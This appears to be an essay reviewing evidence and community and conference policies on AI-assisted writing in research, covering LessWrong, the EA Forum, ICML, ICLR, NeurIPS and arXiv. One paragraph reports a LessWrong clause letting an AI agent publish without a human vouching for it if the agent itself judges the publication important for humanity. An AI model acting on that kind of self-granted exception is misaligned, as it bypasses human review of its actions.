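The best-known measurement of the time saved is from the first months of ChatGPT. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as reports and delicate emails, with an incentive to do well. They gave a random half access to ChatGPT. Access cut the average time by 40%, and independent evaluators rated the results 18% better. According to MIT's *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, some participants said the assignments resembled things they had written in their jobs.

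*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that most participants with ChatGPT submitted its text unchanged or edited it only slightly, spending three minutes on editing on average. Under LessWrong's old guideline of at least one minute for every 50 words, three minutes would be enough for 150 words. So the 40% time saving comes mostly from a practice that Nanda tells researchers to avoid. An author who checks every claim and restores her own emphasis will save less, but the experiment didn't measure how much less. Noy and Zhang also found the largest gains among less skilled participants, so a researcher who already writes well should expect a smaller improvement.

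*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a later field experiment, found a similar effect for work with documents but not for work with data. People who used AI finished the document task 34% faster and scored 17% higher on quality. On the data task, they were no faster and scored 12% lower on quality. A results paper involves both kinds of work, so a model might help with the introduction and do harm where the author interprets a table. Models have improved a lot since both experiments, so the quality figures are probably out of date, but the time it takes a person to read and check a page has changed much less.

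The amount of text the model writes also matters. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Dhillon and colleagues (2024) varied the length of a model's suggestions. Suggested paragraphs improved writers' productivity and the quality of their writing, while suggested sentences did not improve quality. But writers who were given paragraphs felt less satisfied and felt less ownership of the text. This is a problem for light editing as a compromise, because the longer suggestions that improved the writing are the kind of help people object to.

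Nobody appears to have timed alignment researchers writing up their own work, which differs from an assigned task because the author may still be deciding what the results show. There are only personal estimates. *Better Writing Through Claude* reports working about three times faster, after an initial period with no gain. That would cut writing time by 67%, well above the 40% that Noy and Zhang measured among people who barely edited, so it may be optimistic. It could still be right for someone who used to spend an hour stuck on a paragraph. Authors who have to hide the model's style save less time. One LessWrong author, who had started from a handwritten draft, complained to the moderators that removing every sign of AI would take hours and defeat the purpose of using it.

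### Writing in a second language

Most people who write scientific papers are not native speakers of English. One such researcher wrote on LessWrong that models had made writing in English almost as fast as writing in their own language, and that they no longer had to beg a native-speaking colleague to correct a manuscript for free. Journals reject broken English, even though some critics say they would rather read it. The researcher added that broken English makes its author sound stupid, while a model makes the same person sound reasonably intelligent, if humourless.

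This is the fairest argument for drafting with a model, because it concerns people who have ideas but struggle to write them in English. It is consistent with the gap between Chinese and American authors in the biomedical estimates, and it also applies to some native speakers. The blogger who works with Claude, for example, did not speak until three and still finds code easier to write than prose.

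The EA Forum writer rejects the argument as a justification for drafting in English with AI, especially without disclosing it, but would accept an AI translation of something the author wrote in her own language. In the writer's experience, models preserve clarity and precision better when translating a text than when expanding bullet points. If that is right, a good method for a researcher who thinks in Portuguese is to write the whole argument in Portuguese and have a model translate it. The ideas, their order and the strength of each claim would then be hers, and she would have an original to check the English against. This takes longer than sending the model some notes, and it won't suit people who have only ever discussed their field in English.

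She would still find it harder than a native speaker to check the result. To choose "the results suggest" over "the results indicate", she has to know how they differ, and this is the kind of English she wanted help with. Another commenter observed that native speakers have gained an advantage because they can tell when a model's text sounds wrong and correct it. Everyone else risks sounding like a model, and detectors may also mistake their writing for a model's when they write without one.

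The same researcher reports that almost all PhD applications from non-native speakers now come in the same official-sounding model English, so readers no longer judge applicants by it. A letter in a human style stands out favourably. Models have raised the minimum standard of writing, but anyone who can write well without them has an even bigger advantage than before.

### Do a paper's words only carry its results?

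One LessWrong commenter sorts documents by what readers want from them. For a technical specification, the commenter lets Claude choose all the words, since only the decisions matter. The commenter treats research papers in much the same way, because nobody reads them for the prose. This doesn't extend to blog essays and book chapters, because they express ideas that Claude can't understand better than their author does.

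The commenter is right about specifications. By the time someone writes one, the team has made its decisions, and anyone on the team can check whether the document records them correctly. Nanda's writing guide shows why papers are different, although he is the most prominent defender of drafting with a model. He describes a paper as a narrative built on one to three specific claims, and the author has to decide how strong each claim is. The same experiment might support "We found at least one example where X happens" or "X generally happens across a wide range of contexts". If a model's draft replaces the first with the second, the paper reports a different result even though its numbers are still correct.

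The wording also determines which findings an author claims. Nanda gives an example from his work on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Earlier research had used a fairly complex tool to show that the network's internal activity represents the board. Nanda showed that a much simpler tool, a linear probe, was enough, and he had to word the paper so that it claimed only that. The sentence "we show that the network represents the board" would be true, but it would also take credit for the earlier discovery.

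A model can safely choose the words only after the author has decided what they must convey. A researcher who has listed her claims, how confident she is in each and which are new can check any draft against that list. If she instead gives the model her plots and asks what they show, she leaves those decisions to the model. Nanda expands his own papers from bullet points and seeks comments on the points before writing any prose. Some readers also want the author's own wording. The commenter who found that Claude overstated results would rather keep many papers mostly free of machine text, because what matters in those papers is the ideas and how the author conveys them.

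### "I stand by this as if I had written it"

When LessWrong first regulated AI assistance in 2025, it required authors to add significant value to the model's output and to vouch for everything in the result. Nanda similarly held that an author should stand by a piece as if he had written it. A moderator thought this was roughly the right standard but had seen even experienced authors misjudge it, and so didn't trust people to apply it, particularly as models become more persuasive.

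The moderators' evidence is probably biased, because they mostly learn about a model's involvement when the text makes it obvious. Readers have no reason to notice it in a post that is done well. This may explain why one commenter had never noticed a good post that was heavily machine-written, and found that strange because writing one didn't seem that hard. Until Nanda named his four posts, readers had little reason to count them as successes. The moderators' experience therefore can't establish how often careful authors fail, though it does show that an author can sincerely believe she stands by a text and be wrong.

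The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom the EA Forum writer quotes, offers two explanations. A reader easily accepts an approximate word that she would have thought about if she were writing the sentence herself. Experts also choose words that reflect distinctions they aren't aware of making, so they may not notice when a model's wording loses those distinctions.

For example, the EA Forum writer, who knows a lot about the smuggling of AI chips into China, asked Claude Fable 5 for a paragraph introducing the problem. Claude wrote that estimates range from tens of thousands to perhaps more than a hundred thousand chips a year. This is literally true, but the writer thinks the low estimates are almost certainly wrong, so the sentence is misleading. An author who checks only whether the sentence is true will approve it. To catch the problem, she has to ask whether it says what she thinks, which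 is much more tiring to do for every sentence of a long post. Nanda's standard requires this second check, and many authors who believe they meet it have probably done only the first.

Stafiniak doesn't claim to meet it. He describes his role as closer to curating than writing, and presents most of his articles as conjectures on which neither he nor Claude would necessarily stake a reputation. Because he attributes every article to Claude, he doesn't mislead anyone about this. He admits that readers use their picture of the person behind a text to judge which claims matter most to that person, and that mixed prose blurs the picture even when they know how it was written. He plans to distinguish more often between theses he would defend under pressure and those he is only trying out. Alignment researchers could easily do the same, and a reader deciding whether to build on a post would find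 that distinction more useful than a general assurance that the author stands by the whole post.

LessWrong's moderators have suggested two ways to make the test depend less on the author's own impression. She can imagine readers asking why she is so confident of a claim. If that doesn't worry her, one moderator wrote, the result is fine. She can also message the moderators before publishing, explain that a model edited the text heavily but that she stands behind it, and ask them to check. If they agree, she can publish without marking the text as machine output. The moderator who suggested this conceded that it would be a bit of a pain. A moderator can't see what an author believes, but could pick out three confident sentences and ask her where they came from.

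## The case for labelling machine text: the rules of LessWrong and the EA Forum

An author who can't vouch for every sentence of a machine draft could still publish it if she shows readers which parts a model wrote, so they can decide whether to read them. LessWrong and the EA Forum both base their rules on this idea. On LessWrong, the author marks the passages herself, while on the EA Forum, software now scans each post and labels it as a whole.

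The argument for labels draws on reasoning transparency, which effective altruists already valued. It means showing readers how you reached a conclusion and how sure of it you are. Fairless (2026) argued in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* that this should include saying when you have used AI, and urged the EA Forum to make such disclosure a strong norm. The post opens with a note that Fairless drafted it and used Claude and Grammarly for a light copyedit.

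Forum readers differed widely in how much AI writing they were comfortable with. A day earlier, Nick Laing (2026) had asked them about this in *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, and answers in the thread ranged from not a single sentence to all of it. Laing was comfortable with about 30%. A label lets all these people use the same site. One commenter later compared it to the list of ingredients on a packet of food. Another objected that packets need lists because nobody can see what is in the food, whereas a reader can see every word of a post and judge it directly. Readers can judge the words, but they can't see whether the author means them. In Laing's thread, Jeff Kaufman described writing careful replies to a post's arguments, then learning that the author hadn't really been trying to make those arguments and hadn't reviewed the AI's output properly.

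An exchange in the same thread shows how readers can use a disclosure. A commenter who put the acceptable share at roughly 80% argued that AI is just an efficiency tool and that words are a delivery mechanism. The commenter disclosed that Claude had helped draft the comment. Laing asked whether they really believed this or whether the AI had shifted their view a little. The commenter wrote back by hand, agreed that there were tradeoffs, said Claude had influenced them, and lowered their figure to perhaps 70%. Laing might not have thought to ask without the disclosure.

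### LessWrong's rules before 2026

LessWrong's moderators were rejecting machine text before they had a written rule about it. They review every new user's first post before it goes live. They explained in LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* that they list what they reject in a public log, usually with a reason, so that anyone can check their judgment.

In 2024 Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has long written about language models, proposed a rule for LessWrong and similar communities. Authors would have to improve machine text before posting it, and check that the references exist and support the claims and that the model's edits are improvements. Gwern reasoned that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it, because any reader can paste a question into ChatGPT. Gwern wanted moderators to treat anything below this standard as spam and ban the people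 who post it, but did not want to ban AI use itself.

LessWrong adopted a similar rule on 24 March 2025. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* set a guideline of one minute for every 50 words, or 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post. Writers could not include anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and they had to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. But from the start they could put raw machine text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, and nobody would judge its quality as long as the post made sense without it. They could also quote a model in a post about AI if they gave details such as the model and the prompt.

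The policy also covers AI agents that post by themselves. An agent needs a human collaborator who vouches for the result, unless it has information that is not widely known and believes, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This part is still in force.

In practice the clause about style mattered most. One user asked about two comments they had posted in the same discussion. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes and the unaided one had 1. A moderator preferred the unaided comment, and thought the Claude one broke the style clause and might have led to a warning. Another user worried that someone could comply with the rule by typing a vague prompt and proofreading the answer. A moderator replied that the result would almost certainly fail on style.

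Models write in that style by default, so a rule mainly about effort and checking became a rule against sounding like a model. When the moderators replaced it in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they admitted it had been a de facto ban. They had enforced it mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else, which they attributed to how they had set up their moderation system.

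The written rules were also stricter with newcomers. A note on the 2025 policy bars first-time writers from using any AI text. When users asked about disabilities and second languages, a moderator said there would be no exceptions, because the reason for using a model doesn't improve the text and checking people's reasons would take too long.

### What goes in a content block

Since March 2026, authors have had to put "LLM output" in a content block and keep everything else outside it.

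| LLM output | Not LLM output |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote | Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited | Text that a person wrote using facts, arguments or examples found with a model's help |
| Text that a model wrote and a person then edited | Code |

Much depends on the word "substantially", which the moderators define in a footnote as "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments, one moderator put the boundary somewhere between suggesting changes to scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

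A content block has a header with the model's name, a small mark at the end, and text in a sans-serif font instead of the site's usual serif. An author who has edited a model's summary of a conversation can label the block "LLM+Human". If she quotes somebody else and suspects a model wrote the passage, she can name the person and add "suspected LLM usage".

Detection software checks the text outside the blocks. LessWrong already automatically rejected new users' posts that scored above a threshold, but "approved" users, whose posts go live without review, were mostly exempt. The March 2026 policy extended automatic rejection to them, including alignment researchers with ten years of well-received posts. The moderators also lowered the threshold after watching submissions for a few months.

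New users gain little from the blocks, because the moderators still expect to turn down most first posts that consist largely of machine text. For established users, one moderator said, the new policy forbids very little that the old one allowed. That seems right as far as the written rules go, since an established author may now publish pages of machine text without improving it, provided she marks it. But people used to loose enforcement of the old rule will find the new one stricter.

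### Three drafts

A researcher who dictates her thoughts about a failed experiment and has a model clean up the transcript doesn't need a block if any further editing is light. The written definitions might well require one, but a moderator ruled in the comments that transcription is a completely different use, which the moderators hadn't had in mind. She can also accept a model's suggestion to move a section. If the model expanded three dictated sentences into three paragraphs, however, those paragraphs belong in a block.

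Now suppose she writes a 2,000-word essay herself and asks a model to make it flow better, and the model rewrites most of the paragraphs. The whole essay has to go into a block because it counts as LLM output, even though the ideas are hers and she has read the new version twice. To avoid that, she can either return to her own draft, ask the model for suggestions and type in the ones she likes, or ask the moderators for an exemption before she publishes.

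Finally, suppose she spends a week arguing with Claude about whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones, then writes the post by hand, using two counterexamples from the conversation. The post needs no block unless she has "borrowed language" from the model. One reader asked whether this clause covered three words a model had used to describe the reader's own experience. Another called it unworkable, arguing that terms a model suggests become part of how a person thinks. A moderator replied that it covers whole phrases, such as the headings that ChatGPT and Claude often write, but not terms or useful concepts. The moderator also encouraged people to talk to models a lot while writing.

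Some readers think the rule targets the wrong thing. One cared far more about whether a model had supplied the facts and arguments than about whether it had phrased them, and suggested flagging any machine-supplied fact that the author hadn't verified. Another brought up a post about solar storms that LessWrong's moderators had featured and whose author had used models in the research. A moderator defended featuring it. After a commenter on the post said an expert had found most of its plasma physics wrong, the moderator tentatively agreed that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought that most objections to the use of models in the research missed the point. Content blocks can't protect readers from a model's factual errors when an author restates them in her own words, because the rule doesn't require a block for that text.

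The Alignment Forum does not appear to have its own rule, and neither LessWrong policy mentions it. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, so LessWrong's rules presumably apply to them.

### How the EA Forum moved to automatic labels

The EA Forum introduced its rule in May 2026. Its moderators described the rule as a "liberal" option between banning machine text and leaving everything to readers' votes (EA Forum, 2026). They decided against a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the result. The answers to Laing's poll had surprised one moderator on the second point, although some respondents were imagining future models that write as well as humans. The moderators thought votes alone would not be enough, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas and a lot of padding.

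Authors had to disclose machine writing at the top of the post. Some readers objected that the opening line should draw people in or state the main point. A moderator answered that the disclosure is for readers, who might otherwise get through half a post before learning that a model wrote it. He also acknowledged that he wanted to slightly discourage using AI for the final draft.

Within two months the moderators gave up on asking authors to disclose their use of AI. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, were adding unnecessary disclosures, while low-effort generated posts began with a statement that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. As a result, a reader who saw a disclosure couldn't tell whether Claude had fixed some commas or written the entire post. LessWrong has had the same trouble. Its *Moderation Log* from 2025 includes a rejected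 post that opens with a statement that a human wrote it, that ChatGPT helped only with editing and summarizing, and that all the core arguments are the author's own.

Version 2 of the EA Forum's policy, dated 3 July 2026, no longer requires authors to disclose AI use. Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text a model wrote, scans each post. Depending on the score, the post gets no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" and "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators had already been using Pangram internally to decide whether posts needed a disclosure, and had found it remarkably accurate. They chose broad bands over exact scores so that the labels wouldn't depend on Pangram remaining that accurate. They haven't said where the boundaries between bands are, but they have said that some posts with a little machine text will go unlabelled.

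Authors can see their label in advance by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This also lets anyone reword a generated post until the label disappears. Authors who think a label is wrong can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. Comments and quick takes, which are short informal posts, get no labels, but the moderators would like people to disclose AI use there.

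Labelling a post on the EA Forum doesn't lower its position on the page. The moderators separately remove poor and off-topic posts from the front page, and they expect this to include nearly all fully machine-written posts. Their examples of good and bad practice are more relaxed than LessWrong's rule. They recommend co-writing in which a spoken "mind-dump" becomes bullet points, then an essay, then bullet points again, provided it "turns out good". They also allow a non-native speaker to have a model redraft a whole post if she says so at the top. On LessWrong, both posts would probably have to be entirely in content blocks.

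### Do readers take the label as a reason to skip?

Some readers say they skip machine text or would use a label to avoid it. In the comments on LessWrong's March 2026 announcement, one reader reported mostly skipping machine sections. Another said it was good that the blocks marking machine text were subtle, because people would then use them without hesitation and the reader would know whom to ignore. An EA Forum commenter wanted to be told at the top of a post if a model had written half its words, and probably wouldn't read it in that case.

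Neel Nanda thought it would have been pretty destructive to label his own popular posts as machine-written, and said that in practice he would have broken the rule or published them on a personal blog. After looking at the design again, he withdrew his complaint that the blocks were intrusive, but he still expected to learn to associate the new font with text that wasn't worth his time.

The moderator who designed the blocks made them inconspicuous because he thought authors would avoid them if they were too prominent. He wanted readers who were curious about a passage to be able to find out who wrote it, without being constantly reminded. But many readers didn't notice the blocks. One thought that the block in the announcement ended after its first sentence, and another nearly posted a complaint that the announcement broke its own rule. Someone who follows the site through a feed reader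 saw no difference in the text. Gwern had tried a similar change of font on another site to mark editors' insertions, and had often failed to notice it even when it was Gwern's own work. Another LessWrong moderator would have preferred something that looks like a quotation. The case for labelling depends on readers seeing the labels, so the critics of the design have the stronger argument, even if a clearer block puts off some authors.

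When readers skip labelled text, the loss depends on how good the text is. EA Forum commenters who asked for excellent articles written mostly with AI got one suggestion in the thread, a short story. Its author had written a full draft, had Claude redraft it, and combined the best parts of both. The same author finds models least helpful when the text must convey exactly how sure the writer is, as much of alignment researchers' writing must. Nanda's four posts, however, were good and widely read, and many people might have skipped them if they had been labelled. Losing those readers is a real drawback of labelling, but so far it seems to affect only a small number of posts.

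### Mixed writing and the moderators' discretion

Content blocks work well for a paragraph of background that a model wrote and the author pasted in whole, but badly for "cyborg" posts, which mix human and model writing. As alternatives, LessWrong users suggested letting authors choose a tag that rates AI involvement on a scale, or one that describes the process, such as "drafted by LLM, edited by human". One user wanted to mark the human-written sections instead, which would feel less like a punishment.

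A moderator replied that a label such as "50% AI written" would achieve almost none of the policy's goals. A reader who knows that half the post is machine text still can't tell which of the author's stated reactions, if any, a model made up.

The EA Forum has since adopted almost exactly that kind of label. "Partly AI-written" helps readers who want to avoid machine prose, but it does little to help them judge whether the author was really surprised by a result. LessWrong's blocks are better for that purpose when the author can separate her sentences from the model's. When she can't, the whole post goes into one block, and readers learn no more than they would from the EA Forum's label. LessWrong's moderators agreed that the blocks don't fit every case. They were considering letting authors show the prompt and how much a person had edited the text, but were wary of a system too detailed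 for anyone to understand.

Another complaint is that LessWrong's moderators don't apply the policy as they wrote it. The policy counts text that a model wrote and a person then edited as LLM output. Nanda edits text that Gemini has produced from his dictation, so he reasonably concluded that the rule covered him. The moderators told him it didn't. One said that the posts hadn't struck him as slop, and another pointed to the posts' detector scores. Nanda said that the policy should be reworded to match what they had told him. He also suggested counting dictated text as human-written, which one moderator thought reasonable.

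This kind of discretion is probably unavoidable, and it produced a sensible answer in Nanda's case. But it favours authors who ask, or who read a long comment thread. A careful researcher who reads only the policy may put her dictated post in a block and lose half her readers, when a bolder one could publish the same sort of post without a block and be within the rules. Someone who disguises machine text may lose nothing. One commenter also worried about unfinished drafts from before the change, since it would take very long to work out which sentences had come from a model. A moderator replied that such drafts would probably have broken the old rule too, which may be true but wouldn't help anyone who had followed that rule as it was enforced.

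Automatic rejection for established users partly addresses this unfairness, because rejection no longer depends on who the author is. The EA Forum's scan goes further, since it uses the same process to label honest and dishonest authors and nobody has to volunteer for a label. But this creates a different problem, because an author who spent days correcting a machine draft may get the same label as one who pasted it in, and both labels depend on the detector being right.

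### Enforcement so far

Neither forum appears to have published totals for the posts it has rejected or labelled under its 2026 rules. The available numbers are older and all come from LessWrong. In the comments on the 2025 policy, a moderator said the site received four or five machine-written submissions a day, and that they were evidently much worse than the rest. Raemon, also a moderator, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting just one kind of post, in which people announce that they have discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a model. Raemon suspected that models were recommending LessWrong as a place to post such things.

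The 2025 copy of the moderation log lists ten rejected posts. Moderators turned down seven for being generated by a model or relying heavily on one, and another because it was "Not obviously not Language Model". They found the remaining two difficult to evaluate. The ten include a theory of three-dimensional time and a plan for an economy based on responsibility. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the earlier version of the rule mostly kept out newcomers with grand theories. It provides very little evidence of how established alignment researchers fared.

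The log also lets outsiders check for only one kind of error. Anyone can search it for posts that the moderators wrongly rejected, and authors can message the moderators to contest a decision. LessWrong's rejection notice for suspected machine text addresses people who wrote the post themselves and think the moderators made a mistake. But there is no list of machine-written posts that were published without a label, so nobody outside the team can estimate how many there are.

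There is even less evidence about the EA Forum, whose moderators have not said how many posts carry each label, how many authors have disputed one, or how often those authors won. They say on the Forum's policy page that they are trying out the automatic labels and can move the boundaries between the bands if the labels don't work.

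## The case for making authors answer for the content: the rules of conferences and arXiv

Machine learning conferences and arXiv mostly let researchers write with whatever tools they like, but hold all co-authors responsible for every claim, figure and reference in the paper. If they publish a citation that a model invented, they can't blame the model. TsviBT, who made the testimony argument on LessWrong, would agree, but concludes that authors should write the sentences themselves, whereas the conferences only ask authors to check them.

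In principle, making authors answer for the content doesn't depend on detectors of AI-written text. A reviewer who finds that a reference doesn't exist can object without knowing whether a model or a person made it up.

### From ICML's ban to a free choice of tools

ICML started from the opposite position in 2023, when it banned machine-generated text. After authors asked whether they could still have a model correct their grammar, the organisers said the ban covered only text produced entirely by a model, so authors could use one to edit or polish their own writing. They didn't plan to screen submissions with software, and would investigate only when someone raised a serious concern about a paper. The rule therefore let an author have a model rewrite every paragraph of her draft but not write a new one from her notes, though a reviewer probably couldn't have told which she had done.

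ICML has since changed its approach. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the organisers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) treat low-quality AI-generated papers as an abuse of peer review. They also plan to give authors an advanced model that comments on their drafts before the deadline.

NeurIPS comes closest to ignoring which tools authors use. For its 2025 conference, it let them use any tool as long as everything in the paper was correct and original. Authors who used a model only for writing, editing or formatting did not have to declare it, although the organisers asked them to report it in a survey. Only humans could be authors. The organisers could revoke a paper's publication even after the conference, for example if the authors had included a model's references without checking that they existed and were appropriate.

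The main track's 2026 handbook is similar. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to describe models and agents that are an important, original or non-standard part of their method, such as a model that guides a search. They needn't document help with editing or basic coding. (A separate track for position papers was stricter, and its organisers rejected papers in 2026 over machine-written text.)

### What ICLR wants authors to disclose

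Readers of a NeurIPS paper usually won't learn whether a model helped write it, but ICLR's organisers think readers should know. For the 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a model, from fixing grammar to drafting whole sections, in both the paper and the submission form. The organisers based this on an older rule in their code of ethics that authors must acknowledge all contributions to the research. They also wanted a human author to be accountable for the research, even if a model had produced all of it.

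For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* replaces the blanket requirement with two lists of tasks. It requires disclosure for the tasks on one list and recommends it for those on the other. The table pairs some related items.

| Disclosure required | Disclosure recommended |
|---|---|
| Propose or refine hypotheses | Brainstorm, or look for topics and gaps |
| Design experiments or comment on their design | Suggest experimental parameters |
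| Implement methods | Write or edit code |
| Supply key steps of a proof, or help write it | Suggest a structure for the paper |
| Interpret results | Draft parts of the paper |
| Help with translation | Edit the paper for readability |

Every paper must include a disclosure section, which doesn't count towards the page limit. In the sample wording, authors state which tasks on the first list they used a model for and which they didn't. They are also invited to explain how they checked the results, for instance by having two authors test the code.

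LessWrong ranks these uses in almost the opposite order. Only ICLR requires a researcher to disclose that she refined her hypothesis with Claude before writing everything by hand, whereas only LessWrong requires disclosure if she works out the hypothesis alone and has Claude turn her notes into prose.

ICLR's ranking makes sense if disclosure is mainly about credit. Universities and companies hire machine learning researchers mostly for their findings rather than their writing. If a model supplied the key step of a proof, authors who don't disclose this take credit for the model's work. The ranking also helps reviewers decide where to look for serious errors, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof and the quality of the writing doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

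The ranking works less well when the finding depends on its wording, as in the examples from Nanda's writing guide. A researcher who gives a model her plots and asks for a discussion section must disclose that it interpreted her results. But if she interprets them herself and the model overstates a claim while drafting, she can honestly report that it only helped with drafting. In alignment papers, much depends on how far a result from one model generalizes to others, so this kind of drafting is as risky as several tasks on the first list.

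The requirement to disclose translation is odd. An author who writes out her whole argument and has a model translate it must disclose this, while one who has a model draft prose from rough notes need not, although the first author probably did more work. The organisers don't explain why. They may have been thinking of translated data, such as interviews or test questions, or worried that a translation might change technical claims.

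Another item, feedback on research design, may produce a lot of useless disclosures. It covers asking a model what is wrong with a planned experiment, which even people who oppose machine drafting recommend. If nearly everyone does this, nearly every paper will disclose it. Still, a list of tasks is more informative than the general statements that the EA Forum gave up on. An author who writes that no model helped with her proofs has also made a specific statement that colleagues can hold against her if it turns out to be false.

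AI safety researchers also publish at smaller venues. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM's authorship policy, as adopted in 2023, allows generated text if the authors disclose it. They don't have to disclose grammar correction or translation, though ICLR does require disclosure for translation. AIES, a conference on AI ethics, and the safety workshops held alongside the larger conferences issue their own calls for papers, so the NeurIPS rule may not apply there.

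### The penalty for not checking

Authors have little reason to check every claim if nothing happens when they don't. After people complained about machine-written papers at its 2026 conference, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject (refuse without full peer review) papers whose authors had used models extensively without disclosing it. The organisers used detectors to pick out papers for a closer look. Because detectors make mistakes, the organisers acted only if a senior researcher overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. In practice, an author who hid her use of a model but checked its output carefully was unlikely to be penalised.

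Under the ICML rules that Agarwal and colleagues describe, one low-quality AI-generated paper can lead to the desk rejection of every paper submitted by any of its authors. This applies even to a group leader who didn't know what a student had done. The rule gives supervisors a strong reason to read what goes out under their names, but it is hard on a careful student whose own paper is rejected because her supervisor also put his name on somebody else's careless one.

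arXiv has no peer reviewers who might catch errors before publication. Its moderators check that a paper is suitable for the server, but they don't referee it. It holds each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, however the authors produced it, and it asks them to report significant use of text-generating AI. In May 2026 it announced that authors would face a one-year ban if there was "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output.

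*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports examples given by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section. They include invented references and remarks that a model had left in the text, such as a note telling the author to replace a table's illustrative numbers with real ones. Dietterich argued that readers who find such errors can't trust anything in the paper. The note about the table justifies that conclusion, since anyone who had read her own paper once would have deleted it. A single bad reference in a long bibliography is weaker evidence, because an author can run careful experiments and still be lazy about citations.

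Dietterich said that after the ban, authors would need to have their papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them. The terms sounded milder by July, when Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement would apply in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and that arXiv typically lifts it after three accepted papers. arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. If the offending paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv lets the collaboration find and punish the person who posted it.

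All these penalties depend on mistakes that an outsider can point to, such as a broken reference. A model can also make up the researchers' reaction to a result, or make a tentative finding sound slightly too general. The authors are responsible for those mistakes too, but they are unlikely to be penalized for them because outsiders have nothing similar to point to.

### Why arXiv and ICLR also limit numbers

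A paper can be correct and carefully checked but still not worth reviewing. The ICLR 2027 organisers complain that models now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't understand or verify the main claims. They add that current AI systems seem to have poor taste in research questions, even when their results are right. They refer to a post by another conference's organisers about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability". The second word is a dig at interpretability papers, a large part of alignment research.

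ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before, and the organisers say they find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers. Groups of newcomers face a tighter limit and may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. ICLR also publishes all submissions with their authors' names after the review, including the rejected ones. This older practice fits the idea of making authors answer for their work, since they can't hide a bad paper.

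arXiv has added restrictions in several steps. On 31 October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before their authors can post them. According to The Decoder, authors need to show proof of acceptance. arXiv's explanation was that such papers used to be rare and good, but that models had made them easy to mass-produce, and that many of the reviews it received were little more than annotated bibliographies.

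Next, arXiv restricted who could submit. Until January 2026, a first-time author needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Now an established arXiv author in the same field has to endorse her, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported.

The monthly cap that arXiv introduced on 1 October 2026 also limits each person to three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. September submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The time it took to write a paper used to limit how many a person could submit, and Boboris argues that AI has put that limit in doubt.

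Dietterich blamed the problem on a small proportion of authors who submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), he said that this can delay other authors' papers by days or weeks. A cap on everyone is a blunt response to a few heavy users, as Avasthi (2026) complains in a post that Claude organised from a rant and Avasthi then revised. The cap counts only the person who submits the paper, so a paper mill (a business that produces papers for sale) can rotate submitters. Rejected papers also count, so one unlucky judgment by a moderator uses up half of an honest author's monthly allowance.

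Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap. But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. One month is too short to tell whether submissions would have grown faster without the cap.

### Were review papers the problem?

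When arXiv restricted reviews and position papers, it gave no figures to show that they contained more machine-generated text than other papers. In January 2026, Elazar and Antoniak tested this premise in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*. They had a language model use titles and abstracts to sort computer science papers on arXiv into reviews (including position papers) and all other papers. Then they estimated how much of each group was machine-generated, once from word frequencies and once with the detector Pangram.

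Both methods supported the premise. Pangram classed 43.3% of reviews from 2025 as machine-generated, against 23.3% of other papers. The word-frequency method estimated 28.2% and 18.9%. The team had to correct that method's estimates for bias because it also flagged 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of other papers written before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of the older papers in the team's test.

But reviews are a small share of computer science papers. The team estimated 4,783 machine-generated reviews and 26,801 other machine-generated papers, nearly six times as many. If arXiv restricted reviews to reduce the amount of machine-generated text, it chose the smaller source.

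These counts come from abstracts, which authors may polish with a model even if they write the rest themselves. When the team ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it classed only 58% as machine-generated. The share was lower for reviews (51%) than for other papers (59%), so counting full texts would probably make the imbalance slightly larger.

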